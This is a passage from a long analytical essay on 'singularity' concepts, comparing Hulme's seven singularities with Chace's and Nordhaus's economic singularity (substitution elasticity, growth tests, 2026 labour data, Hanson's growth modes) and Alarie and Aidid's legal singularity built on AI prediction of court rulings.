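The causal links are much stronger than the logical ones. On another podcast, More Intelligent Tomorrow, Hulme and his host, Ben Taylor, thought that a self-improving AI could transform medicine, mathematics and farming, and so help bring about the economic singularity. If superintelligence arrives first, the future of work, ageing and energy will depend largely on what it does and who, if anyone, controls it. The seven singularities would then be closer to one event with six sets of consequences. If superintelligence arrives last, or never, the others remain separate problems that need different remedies. Hulme's dates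 make it a real possibility that superintelligence will come first. In 2024 he said that it might come in 2030, and in January 2026 AI Magazine reported that he had cut a forty-year timeline to within the decade.

The singularities also affect one another. Satalia asks how a company would develop new talent if long-lived employees never retired, but that hardly matters if machines have taken over most of the work. A system that could authenticate every recording might have to track who made it, when and where, so a good outcome under the political heading could bring the legal singularity closer. If each of the seven could turn out well or badly independently of the others, there would be 128 possible combinations. Hulme gives the two extremes for each singularity but not the likely combinations, which would probably be more useful to anyone making plans.

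### Predicting past an unseeable point

Before the podcast, Solomon Khan, a listener who runs a technology company, wrote in to ask how much credibility an AI expert has in predicting society after superintelligence, since people who talk about the singularity seemed to him to be "just making wild guesses". Krohn added that if nobody can see past a singularity, it is unclear how thinking about it can make anyone better at predicting what comes after.

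Hulme answered that he tries to "give people the boundaries of what could happen" rather than predict, and that the outcome depends on the decisions people make. He agreed with much of Khan's complaint, saying that technologists have a loud voice at the moment but that historians, psychologists and philosophers should be working on these questions too. Krohn added in defence that people who think about the future will probably handle it better than people who don't.

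Hulme's answer runs into difficulty because boundaries are also claims about what lies beyond the singularity. Saying that automation will end somewhere between social unrest and universal abundance rules out every other outcome, but if the horizon hides the future completely, we can't know the range of outcomes either.

An older meaning of "singularity" suits Hulme better. The website Transpolitica quotes the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote about "singular points" such as a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside. At a watershed between two valleys, a deviation too small to notice decides which one the rock falls into, so no one can predict it. But a person standing there can see both valleys and describe them in detail. Hulme does something very similar with his pairs of outcomes. The comparison also explains why he thinks human decisions matter so much,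 since near a watershed even a small push can decide the outcome. On this reading, though, his rule changes from a point that people cannot see beyond to a point where they cannot tell which outcome will follow.

Even then, Hulme's two valleys have to cover every possible outcome, and they may not. Food and energy could become almost free while people who had lost their jobs rioted over housing or political power, which would be both his good economic outcome and his bad one at the same time.

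Hulme does make forecasts, mostly about the technology. In August 2024 he compared large language models to "intoxicated graduates" and expected them to reach master's level in about six months, PhD level eighteen months later, in August 2026, and the level of a professor around August 2029. This timeline now looks too slow, at least in mathematics, given the papers that OpenAI's model had written by October 2026. Hulme claimed no right to say what such machines would do to society, but he predicted that for the next ten years AI would create new opportunities for people to contribute. He said that beyond that nobody really knows what they are talking about.

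That remark raises a further doubt about the rule, because a ten-year limit moves with the forecaster. For a forecast made in 2024 the limit is 2034, and for one made in 2034 it will be 2044. The limit may reflect how poorly people forecast economies in general, whether or not there is a singularity. To show that the economic singularity has its own horizon, Hulme would have to explain why forecasts fail at that event in particular.

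### Already inside?

Hulme also told Krohn that people might already be living in some of these singularities, though he did not say which. The political one is the obvious candidate, and he had an example from his own company, WPP. Two months earlier, somebody had made a deepfake of its chief executive and tried to use it maliciously, but Hulme knew it was fake. The incident shows that the threat is real and that people could still tell what was true.

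Most of the entries have no threshold for deciding whether they have happened. Surveillance and misinformation grow by degrees, and Hulme does not say how much of either is enough. "The majority of paid labour" is more definite, since it means over half, though someone would still have to decide whether to count jobs, hours or wages. For the technological entry, Hulme speaks of a machine a million times smarter than people, but nobody has a scale for measuring that. Curing death is a clear enough event, but the first people who never had to die would look for decades like anyone else in good health. Hulme says some scientists believe that such people are alive today, in which case the cure could be on its way without anyone being able to confirm it.

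The same question came up about the technological singularity in July 2026, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reported that experts disagreed with him, because AI could not yet learn as it went along or make itself smarter. Their objection is about Good's feedback loop and does not strictly apply to Hulme's entry, which requires a certain level of intelligence, however the machine reached it.

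If people inside one of these singularities can still describe their situation and make plans, then either the point was never as hard to see beyond as the rule requires or they passed it too gradually to notice. It is hard to see how Hulme's list could include transitions already under way and still keep to points that nobody can see beyond.

### Seo's sciences and Dawson's facets

The economist S. Niggol Seo also has one singularity per heading, but his headings are sciences. Seo (2024), in *The Economics of Singularities of Science Elucidated with Buddhist Thoughts*, covers five:

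- a strangelet, a piece of strange matter that some scientists feared the Large Hadron Collider might create, leading to a black hole and the end of the universe
- AI that spreads chaos and distrust among people
- a singularity in mRNA virology
- human cloning, or linked failures among organs grown from stem cells
- the creation of consciousness by neuroscientists

Seo defines each singularity from the literature of its own field. He thinks mainly of catastrophes that could end civilizations, whereas Hulme looks for paired outcomes. Seo connects "singularity" with bifurcations in mathematics and with tipping points, thresholds past which a small further push moves a system into a different state that is hard to reverse. One response he discusses is precaution, on the grounds that research cannot remove the uncertainty about the chance of extreme disaster. Critics reply that people and societies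 are good at adapting.

Two of Seo's events closely resemble Hulme's. Making consciousness corresponds roughly to the ethical singularity, and both lists include distrust, though Seo files it under AI and Hulme under politics. That difference is more evidence that the headings depend on who makes the list. The strangelet fits under neither intelligence nor accelerating progress, and it does not meet Hulme's rule, because we can foresee what would follow the end of the universe.

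The futurist Ross Dawson avoids some of these problems by treating the singularity as a single idea that people approach from different sides. In *The Six Facets of the Singularity*, he wrote that two people discussing the singularity always have different things in mind, and he offered six facets as a common frame for the conversation: accelerating returns, AI that surpasses people in every domain, transhumanism (using technology to remake human bodies and minds), superabundance, existential risk and the event horizon. GBA Global's *Understanding the Six Facets of the Singularity* (2023) shows that the framework existed by July of that year.

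Like Sandberg's nine meanings, Dawson's six facets mix different kinds of things, but they include the merger with machines. Dawson also says that some of the facets contradict each other, so he does not need all six to happen. He differs most from Hulme in treating the event horizon as one facet among six, which means a person can expect superabundance and still think the future will be fairly easy to foresee. Hulme requires an event horizon for every entry on his list. By his rule, the economic singularity does not qualify if someone can foresee a world without paid work.

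## The economic singularity

Hulme took the term "economic singularity" from Calum Chace, who uses it for a future in which machines do most paid work and society has to find another way to distribute income. The economist William Nordhaus uses the same term for a point after which economic growth keeps accelerating. People easily confuse the two ideas because both start from machines that replace human labour.

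### Chace's two singularities

Chace (2015), in *Two Singularities*, argued that the world may face an economic singularity as well as a technological one, and that the economic one will probably come much earlier. The technological one requires superintelligence, but much less capable machines could take most people's jobs. In 2015 he thought this had hardly begun, but he expected it within three decades.

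Chace called the change a singularity because he thought a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would not be enough, though many people expect it to solve the problem of mass unemployment. He believed even Americans would accept one once most of them plainly could not find work. But a small minority would still own most of the wealth and carry on nearly all economic activity. With the technology of the coming decades, its members might be tempted to separate themselves from everyone else physically and mentally as well as financially. The historian Yuval Harari calls the two resulting classes "the gods and the useless". Chace doubted that capitalism and liberal democracy would work in such a world, and he could not see what should replace them or how to get there without turmoil. His singularity is therefore a point beyond which people cannot foresee their institutions,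 rather than the thoughts of superhuman minds, as in Vinge's version.

The payroll company ADP (2018) quotes both outcomes in Chace's book: a "technological authoritarian regime" that rules the masses and "an economy of radical abundance". These resemble Hulme's two outcomes, social unrest and nearly free essentials.

Chace's definition has become stricter. In *The Economic Singularity* (2016), he expected most people to become unemployable. In *The economic singularity discussion paper and questions*, he puts the event at the moment when machines can do every paid task cheaper, better and faster than people. Hulme requires only that machines can do most paid work, which could happen long before they can do all of it. Even under Chace's stricter definition, people could still have jobs if they undercut the machines by accepting less money, though they might then earn too little to live on.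 The futurist David Wood allows for this in *Disbelieve?* (2024), on his blog dw2, by defining the change as one after which most people cannot earn a sufficient income from paid work.

Economists usually object that machines have been replacing workers for centuries without causing lasting mass unemployment. Automation makes production cheaper, and people spend what they save on other things, which somebody has to make. Chace (2025) grants that this is mostly right about the past. Wood replies that new demand creates new tasks, but nothing guarantees that people will be better at them than machines, and companies can spend their extra income on more technology instead of more staff. The objection is a good reason to distrust predictions about any particular wave of automation, but it is much weaker when applied to machines that can learn new tasks as quickly as the economy creates them.

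### Elasticity of substitution

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), Nordhaus starts from the observation that cheap computing does not by itself speed up economic growth. Consumers still need physical goods such as food, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials. Whether cheap computing speeds up growth depends on how easily information can replace them.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour. If firms respond by using 2 per cent more computing per worker, σ is 2, and computing takes a larger share of their spending. If they use only 0.5 per cent more, σ is 0.5, and computing's share falls.

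A standard formula shows what this does to growth. Let M be the amount of machine work, adjusted for quality, L the amount of labour and Y output:

Y = [½M<sup>(σ − 1)/σ</sup> + ½L<sup>(σ − 1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ − 1)</sup>

If L is fixed at 1 and M starts at 1, machines and workers initially each earn half of all income. The formula then reduces to 2M/(M + 1) for σ = 0.5 and to [(√M + 1)/2]<sup>2</sup> for σ = 2.

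| | Start | 100 times the machine work | 10,000 times the machine work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **σ = 0.5** | | | |
| Output | 1 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Labour's share of income | 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
| Wages, compared with the start | 1 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| **σ = 2** | | | |
| Output | 1 | 30 | 2,550 |
| Labour's share of income | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| Wages, compared with the start | 1 | 5.5 | 50.5 |

When σ is 0.5, every product still needs some human work, so the supply of labour limits output, which can never more than double. Workers end up with almost all the income. If machine work grows by 10 per cent a year, output grows by 5 per cent a year at first and then hardly at all. When σ is 2, machines can do more and more of the job. With the same growth in machine work, output growth climbs from 5 per cent a year towards 10. Wages rise fiftyfold by the time output reaches 2,550 times its initial level,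 even though labour's share of income has fallen from half to 1 per cent. When σ is 1, the shares stay constant and growth is steady.

In this example growth cannot exceed 10 per cent a year. Nordhaus's model has no such ceiling because part of output goes into making more information capital (computers, software and the like), which also improves every year. Suppose this capital already earns nearly all income, its quality improves by 10 per cent a year, and its stock grows by 5 per cent. Ignoring wear and tear, output then grows by about 15 per cent. Better capital produces more output to reinvest, so the stock's growth rate rises by a tenth each year. After twenty years the stock is growing by 34 per cent a year and output by about 44 per cent. Robin Hanson noted in his blog post *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

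With σ at 1.25 and a constant workforce, growth in Nordhaus's simulation exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. In year 80, wages were growing by 200 per cent a year. The curve is a double exponential, like Kurzweil's, so it does not become infinite on any date. Nordhaus instead placed the singularity at the point where economic growth passes 20 per cent a year.

The formula is less reliable at its extremes. In *The role of substitution elasticity in Domar aggregation*, Nakano and Nishimura (2025) studied industries that buy from one another. In one example with two industries, σ is 1.5, and the other's product could make up about 77 per cent of each industry's costs, with labour making up the rest. If both industries became 67 per cent more productive, the labour needed per unit of output would fall to zero. Nakano and Nishimura warn that this happens only because the formula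 allows unlimited substitution. In a real factory, the last few workers may be much harder to replace than the rest.

Estimates of σ do not settle which case applies. Nordhaus later reviewed them and found that the value for labour and capital in the whole economy was too close to 1 to place reliably on either side. He found signs that information capital substitutes more easily than capital in general, though recent evidence on equipment pointed the other way.

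### Nordhaus's seven tests

Nordhaus therefore looked for signs of accelerating growth. He tested one prediction about consumers and six about production, using American data up to about 2014.

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a rising share of their money on goods whose prices fall fastest | The share fell slightly, slowing consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year at most | Negative |
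| Productivity growth speeds up | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight downward trend | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It rose by nearly half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | The decline slowed from about 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| The capital stock grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Negative |
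| Information capital makes up a rising share of all capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012, though computers and related equipment slipped after 1990 | Positive |
| Wage growth speeds up | It fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

Capital earned about 40 per cent of income in 2013. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when that share reaches 80 per cent. If the share kept rising at its recent pace, it would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would take longer to dominate. Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near", but he called the conclusion tentative and suggested repeating the tests.

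Nordhaus also considered whether official statistics were failing to capture a boom. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had argued that they miss much of what Silicon Valley produces, such as free apps. Nordhaus answered that businesses buy 77 per cent of information technology, and any benefit to them shows up in what they sell. For consumers, he valued the leisure time people spend online at about 0.7 per cent of national output. Spread over twenty years, that would add only 0.04 percentage points to annual productivity growth. This is a good answer to Varian for 2015, but the calculation would need to be redone for AI assistants.

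The projections are weaker than the tests because they assume that capital's share will keep rising at the pace of 2000–2013, when no machine could do most office work. A singularity would consist largely of a change in that pace. In a forum discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter accepted that the results count against a singularity soon, but noted that Nordhaus had used a small amount of fairly short-term data and a model with strong assumptions. The commenter did not dismiss a singularity by 2100, and would have put the chance somewhere below 50 per cent on economic arguments of this kind alone.

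### The tests in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the exercise every month. It starts from the six indicators in the published version of the paper, Nordhaus (2021), which differ slightly from those of 2015. The lab keeps three: productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share. It drops the elasticity of substitution and unrecorded productivity gains because nobody can measure them promptly and reliably. It also drops the ratio of capital to output because it is unsure which way the ratio should move. The ratio may rise at first if machines accumulate before they raise output much, but in an economy driven by ever better machines it should eventually fall, as each unit of capital produces more.

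The worked example supports the lab on this point. When σ is 2, machine work per unit of output rises from 1 to 3.9 and then levels off just below 4. When σ is 0.5, it rises to about 5,000 because the added machines have no workers to operate alongside them. A steeply rising ratio would therefore be better evidence of poor substitution than of a coming singularity, and Nordhaus's negative result on this test should be given little weight.

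On 1 July 2026 the lab rated its twelve indicators as follows:

- strong evidence: capital's share of income, and software and research as a share of business assets
- mild evidence: real interest rates, electricity generation, information equipment as a share of all equipment, and software's share within software and research
- neutral: growth in output, in labour productivity, in total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain) and in energy use, along with two measures of how much of a product's price goes to capital along its whole supply chain

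The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". An earlier version of the tracker differed only in rating interest rates neutral. In that version, Phil Trammell, an economist at the lab, said that the macroeconomic data still contained little evidence of a rapid wave of automation.

The lab rates an indicator "strong" if it falls in the top 5 per cent of the range expected had it stayed around its 2010 level. An indicator that was already rising before 2010 can therefore qualify by continuing to rise, and according to the lab's notes, both strong indicators did so. By chance alone, two or three of the twelve indicators would be rated mild or strong. Six were, but four of those measure the share of income or assets that belongs to capital, information equipment or software, so they are not six separate signs. Every measure of growth, the subject of Nordhaus's claim, was neutral.

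Interest rates are an awkward indicator because Nordhaus and the lab disagree about which way they would move. Nordhaus wrote that real rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated. The lab expects them to rise, because people who expect to be much richer soon will save only for a high return, and because more productive capital earns more. The lab's prediction fits Nordhaus's equations better than his own does, since in those equations each unit of capital produces more every year.

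Twelve days after that update, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement in which economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. The statement does not contradict the tracker, because it concerns much more powerful AI, while the tracker measures the effects that have reached the national accounts. The signatures show what the experts fear, but they add nothing to the lab's data.

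### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson thinks economic singularities of the growth kind have already happened. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he found that three periods of exponential growth fitted 54 estimates of world output over two million years well.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | – |
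| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144-fold |

If a new growth mode brought a speed-up in the same range as earlier ones, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson described the arrivals of farming and industry as singularities and forecast that a third might cut the doubling time to between a week and a month.

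Three modes provide only two transitions, and the 6.3-year doubling time for industry was never observed. The world economy would have to grow by about 11.6 per cent a year to double that fast. Hanson got the figure by fitting a curve that treats the present as the middle of a slow transition, in which the actual doubling time was about 15 years. In the same paper, a simple sum of four exponentials fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7. It gave industry a doubling time of 15 years and added a mode before it that matches no obvious period of history. The choice of formula therefore affects both the number of transitions and their size. The magazine article mixes the two versions by applying speed-ups of 60 to 250 times to the 15-year figure, which gives three weeks to three months rather than a week to a month.

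Hanson assumes that there will be another jump and that its size comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. If so, with only two past jumps, the chance that the size of the next falls between them is one in three. Hanson hesitantly adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, which gives three past jumps and raises the chance that the next falls within their range to one in two. The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks looks precise only because a few numbers happen to lie close together. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* calls the assumption that the next jump will resemble the others "a bit hard to swallow".

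The dates are even less certain. Hanson's estimates for the transition ran from 1963 to 2162, depending on which past mode the next one resembles and how he counted doublings. He also tested his models by using only data up to 1900 to forecast growth in the twentieth century. The sum of four exponentials forecast a 35-fold increase in world output over the century, close to the actual 37-fold increase. The three-mode model, which he preferred, forecast only a 22-fold increase because it put the industrial transition forty years too late.

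The data on hunting are even sparser. Hanson had only two population figures from before 10,000 BC: about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. They can suggest an average growth rate but can't show that growth was steady. In the abstract of the newer version of his paper, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

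With industrialization, output went from doubling every 900 years or so to doubling every 15, a roughly sixtyfold change that someone extrapolating from the farming era would have thought absurd. Steady recent growth therefore doesn't prove that growth will stay steady. But growth has not been moving towards another jump. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found that over the last half-century it had fallen far behind the long-run accelerating trend. In Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, David Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, and concludes that nobody can be sure whether this one is different.

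### One singularity without the other

The Industrial Revolution also shows that Nordhaus's singularity could happen without Chace's. Growth sped up enormously, but most people kept working for a living. In Nordhaus's simulation, too, everyone stays employed, and wages soar even as labour's share of income falls towards zero. Workers would be rich by present standards but much poorer than the owners of capital.

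The simplest case of mass automation without accelerating growth is a machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker. If wages make up 60 per cent of a company's costs and machines can do all the work for 10 per cent less, the company has reason to replace everyone, but its total costs fall only once, by 6 per cent. If this happened across the economy, it would be catastrophic for employment but would produce only a modest, one-off gain in output.

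Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, came close to holding this combination of views. He wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, and that productivity would keep rising without accelerating much. But he expected most of the gains to go to workers. Nordhaus thought Simon was wrong about growth, because machines that fully replace people can also build more machines, so labour no longer limits output. That argument is good if the machines can do every job and have enough energy, materials and permission to expand, but much weaker if they can do 60 per cent of jobs and the rest remain a bottleneck.

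In *Capitalism In The Age Of Robots*, Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, expects almost all work to be automated eventually, but argues that very fast technological progress leads to slow measured growth. He argues that displaced workers move into low-productivity jobs or into contests in which one side's gain is another's loss, and that national output doesn't count many of the real benefits to consumers. If he is right, unemployment could also stay low for a long time while machines took over the most productive work.

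The two singularities would most probably arrive together if machines could do nearly everything. Hanson compares human jobs to land above a rising sea of tasks that machines do better. While the sea climbs a slope, it floods a few jobs at a time and the remaining ones become more valuable, as car design did when cars were mass-produced. If it reaches a wide plateau, a small rise floods a huge number of jobs at once. Human labour would then no longer earn most income, and growth would speed up because factories can make machine workers faster than families can raise and educate children.

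Nordhaus gives an example of workers whose skill machines replaced. In the nineteenth century employers paid a premium for "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once. Calculating machines were a perfect substitute, and demand for the skill fell to nothing. If machines were a perfect substitute for all unskilled labour, unskilled wages would fall along with the price of machines, even while skilled wages rose. Chace's problem of distribution would then affect part of the population before it affected everyone, and its severity would depend largely on who owned the machines and how governments taxed them.

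### Jobs, productivity and the argument from delay

Chace's singularity is not visible in the American labour market. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026) put unemployment at 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reported that the bank Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, and the total is roughly one job in 800 in an economy with some 160 million. Goldman also estimated that there were 319,000 more construction jobs connected with data centres than the trend would predict. Building AI infrastructure may so far have created more jobs than companies say AI has destroyed, though laid-off graphic designers, for example, are unlikely to get many of them.

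Neither figure measures automation directly. The layoff count leaves out jobs that companies never filled because software could do the work, and it may include cuts that managers blamed on AI but made for other reasons. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for a job and counts a former engineer who now drives a taxi as employed. The two figures could therefore miss a good deal of disruption, but not the loss of most paid work.

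People who expect mass automation reply that unemployment figures lag. In his discussion paper, Chace allows that the shift might be gradual but thinks economic forces will probably make it sudden. If a machine can do nine of a job's ten tasks, the employer still needs a person for the tenth, and that person may become more productive and better paid. When the machine can do the tenth, the job disappears. On this view, unemployment would be low shortly before mass job losses, so a rate of 4.0 per cent is weak evidence against them. But it isn't evidence for them either, because unemployment would also be low if machines could never do the tenth task. Falling pay and hiring in the jobs where machines already do nearly everything would be better early signs.

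Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs a lab at Stanford, believes that new technologies follow a J-curve. Companies first spend heavily on training people and reorganizing their work, which produces little that statisticians can count, and the gains come later. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported his view that American productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the "harvest phase". Five months later, his own lab's tracker found no break in labour productivity growth. Both can be right, because growth can double from a weak year to a good one and still be well within its normal range.

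*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, also disputes what caused the improvement. Productivity is output divided by hours of work, so it rises if output grows faster or if hours fall. In the boom of 1995–2000, American output grew by about 5 per cent a year, well above its usual 3 per cent. After the 2009 financial crisis, productivity rose because employers cut labour faster than output fell, and CSIS finds that the recent rise resembles the one in 2009. CSIS also rejects the counterargument that AI is now at the stage personal computers had reached before their benefits appeared in the statistics.

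If CSIS is right, the recent productivity figures do not support Nordhaus's singularity, which requires output itself to accelerate. Producing the same amount with fewer hours is closer to what Chace predicts, but hours can fall for other reasons, such as retirement, lower immigration and a weak economy. The fall would support his claim only if it were largest in the work that AI does best. Goldman does see AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, which fits that pattern, though on a very small scale.

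## The legal singularity

Like the economic singularity, the legal singularity refers to two ideas, but these have even less in common. Benjamin Alarie, a tax law professor at the University of Toronto, coined the term in 2016 for a future in which data and prediction make the law so complete that people almost always know how it applies to them and can foresee what the courts will decide. Hulme uses it for surveillance so complete that the state or company that controls it can predict and steer what people do. Either could happen without the other. A village with a short, clear legal code would have Alarie's kind of certainty without any surveillance, and a dictatorship could watch everyone while applying its laws arbitrarily.

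### Alarie and Aidid's complete law

Alarie came to the idea while chairing his law school's curriculum committee, as he recalls in EY's *Revolutionizing law with AI* (2024). Nobody had overhauled the curriculum for forty years, so he asked what might change legal work over the next forty, and machine learning seemed the obvious answer. *The Path of the Law* (Alarie, 2016) predicted three gradual changes in tax law. People would rely less on vague standards that a court applies after the event and more on detailed rules they can query beforehand. Those rules would distribute taxes and benefits ever more precisely. Eventually tax law, and every other field of law, would be complete and more or less stable.

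He developed the argument in a 2023 book with his Toronto colleague Abdi Aidid. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People often cannot tell what the law requires of them. Lawyers are expensive, rules are vague and courts apply them inconsistently, which favours whoever can pay for the best advice.
2. Law consists almost entirely of text, and no lawyer can read all of it. Aidid repeats a remark that Abraham Lincoln's only limit as a lawyer was the number of books he could carry on his horse.
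3. A computer can analyse every past decision in a field, work out how judges weigh the facts, and predict how they would rule on new ones.
4. If people can get that prediction before they act, a vague standard starts to work like a clear rule.
5. Governments can use similar tools to write better and finer laws, down to "microdirectives" such as a speed limit for one driver, based on that driver's experience.
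6. Eventually practically any legal question has "an instantaneous and just resolution".

In a mostly favourable review, *Techno-Utopianism for Lawyers?*, Alschner (2023) adds that Aidid and Alarie imagine a mix of automated systems and human networks deciding millions of cases in place of today's courts. Steps 1 to 4 don't fully support the last step, because prediction could make answers instantaneous without making them just.

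The complete law would be complicated. Aidid told EY that complicated economies need complicated laws, and that the law only has to be knowable. Alarie went further in a 2016 paper, which *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (Eliot, 2020) quotes at length, saying that the finished system would be "beyond the complete understanding of any person". People would then know the answer without being able to follow the reasons, which fits awkwardly with the book's promise of "universal legal literacy".

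### Employee or contractor?

One of Aidid's examples is whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor, which affects taxes and benefits. No single fact settles it. Suppose a driver owns her van and pays for the fuel, but delivers for only one company, which sets her routes and hours. Owning the van and paying for fuel suggest she is a contractor, while the other facts suggest she is an employee. A lawyer would read some of the similar cases and make an educated guess.

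Alarie's team tried to do better with software. York University reports that they collected hundreds of worker-status decisions by the Tax Court of Canada and used most of them to train a program, which worked out how much weight judges gave each factor. They then ran the program on the facts of the remaining cases. It classified each worker as an employee or a contractor and gave a confidence percentage.

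If the program is 92 per cent confident that the driver is an employee, the company can hire her as one. It can also let her choose her own routes and work for its competitors, then run the program again. Neither side has to wait for a dispute to learn her likely status, but the prediction applies only to that driver. According to TaxProf Blog's *Blue J Predicts Worker Classification in the Gig Economy* (2021), Alarie and his colleague Kathrin Gardhouse studied gig companies such as Uber and concluded that nobody can properly classify an entire workforce at once.

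Knowing the answer may not help the driver much. Davidov (2024), in *Using AI to Mitigate the Employee Misclassification Problem*, points out that employers in effect choose a worker's status, because a worker who disagrees has to start legal proceedings. He proposes that companies should need permission before engaging anyone as a contractor. A state-run system would grant or refuse permission based on an AI prediction of the law, and either side could still go to court. The prediction would set the driver's status until somebody challenged it, so a wrong one would do more damage than bad advice.

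### What the accuracy figures show

Alarie also runs Blue J, a company that sells legal prediction and tax research. Blue J's *Why it's important to correctly classify workers in Canada's growing gig economy* describes a test in which one of the company's older programs predicted 36 of 40 cases correctly, or 90 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 77 to 96 per cent. The score should also be compared with a baseline. If 30 of the 40 workers had been employees, a program that always answered "employee" would have scored 75 per cent. The legal scholar Christopher Markou reports in *Engineered Autopoiesis* (2026) that Aidid and Alarie's models were right more than 90 per cent of the time about the economic substance doctrine, which American courts use against transactions with no real purpose except to save tax.

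Decided cases differ from everyday ones in ways that could make these scores too low or too high. People tend to go to court when both sides think they might win, so the software may do better on ordinary workers' cases than on those that reach court. But it is trained on facts that a judge has already settled after hearing the evidence. The driver and the company may disagree about who set her hours, and the program cannot determine which of them is right. In 2016, Alarie expected arguments about facts to continue and only arguments about the legal consequences of agreed facts to become rare.

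Alschner objects that machine-learning systems give probabilities, as lawyers already do, whereas the legal singularity is supposed to bring something close to certainty. Logic-based systems, which translate legislation into computer code, do give one definite answer, and the Canadian government has run trials of them. But messy law is hard and often impossible to write as code. However, Alarie's phrase, the "practical elimination" of uncertainty, allows for a little doubt, and a forecast that was right 99 times in 100 would probably satisfy most people.

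If a case is so close that judges would split evenly over the driver, the best possible forecast is 50 per cent. Even perfect prediction would not reduce that uncertainty, and only a court or a legislature could settle the question. Completing the law therefore depends more on the fifth step, in which governments rewrite it, than on the third.

These scores come from specialized programs and are a poor guide to what the general-purpose models of 2026 can do. Alschner was surprised that a book published in 2023 said so little about large language models, since GPT-4 had already passed the American bar exam. By 2026 the company Alarie runs had more than 5,000 organizations as customers, including Big Four accounting firms. Professionals evidently find its tax research useful, but customer numbers don't measure accuracy. Exam results don't measure prediction either, because exam questions have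 agreed answers. A good test of a current model would use only rulings issued after its training ended, since the outcomes of earlier ones might be in its training data.

### Bias, new cases and feedback

A forecast that the driver will lose predicts only what judges are likely to do, including any mistakes they make, so even a perfect forecast does not show that she ought to lose. A judge who rules against her has to give reasons, and she can attack those reasons on appeal.

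Weber (2020), in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, imagined a program called Singulatim that learns from the existing legal system and so makes its inequalities permanent. Aidid and Alarie answer that problems which begin in society, such as racial bias in arrests, need fixing there and not in the data. They also say that studies of American federal cases show that ordinary legal reasoning already misclassifies workers in predictable ways, which particularly harms women and people of colour. This is a fair point about courts, but it gives more reason for Weber's worry, because software of this kind learns from court decisions. Eliot suggests that a more intelligent system might detect the bias and correct for it. Its output would then differ from what the courts would actually decide, so it would no longer be predicting their decisions.

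New cases cause a different problem, because one new precedent can displace many old ones in case law, but in machine learning, as the computer scientist Reuben Binns puts it, "fresh data adds to, but does not overrule the model globally". If a supreme court ruled that anyone whose hours an app controls is an employee, that decision would outweigh hundreds of earlier ones, but a model trained on all of them equally would hardly change its answer. Engineers can deal with this by retraining the model or by giving a language model the new ruling.

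Markou and his colleague Simon Deakin argue that judges can stretch an old concept to cover a new situation and so break with precedent while applying it. Such a ruling is much harder to foresee. They think machine learning can copy only the backward-looking part of legal reasoning, in which appeals correct earlier errors. That looks less convincing now that language models can also write arguments for stretching an old concept. But a court still has to choose between the arguments, and the choice often depends on values. More data on past rulings will not settle a disagreement about whether gig workers deserve sick pay. Eliot also cites the legal scholar D'Amato, who held that law becomes less certain over time as rules gain exceptions. A complete law would have to reverse that tendency permanently.

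Successful prediction would also degrade the data it relies on. Suppose 1,000 worker-status disputes arise each year and the software predicts the outcome of 900 with high confidence. The parties settle those, and only 100 reach a judge. If judges then changed their minds about the supposedly clear cases, hardly anyone would find out, because so few would reach court. Companies would also learn to write contracts that only just qualify as contractor agreements under the software's scoring, and the old rulings would describe contracts that nobody uses any more.

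### Markou's engineered autopoiesis

Most of these critics object that the legal singularity would not work as promised. Markou argues that even if it worked perfectly, "what it promises is no longer law". His objection is about how a legal system keeps itself going. He thinks Aidid and Alarie have prepared answers for critics who believe legal reasoning has an essence that computers can't copy, and for critics such as Weber who defend particular principles.

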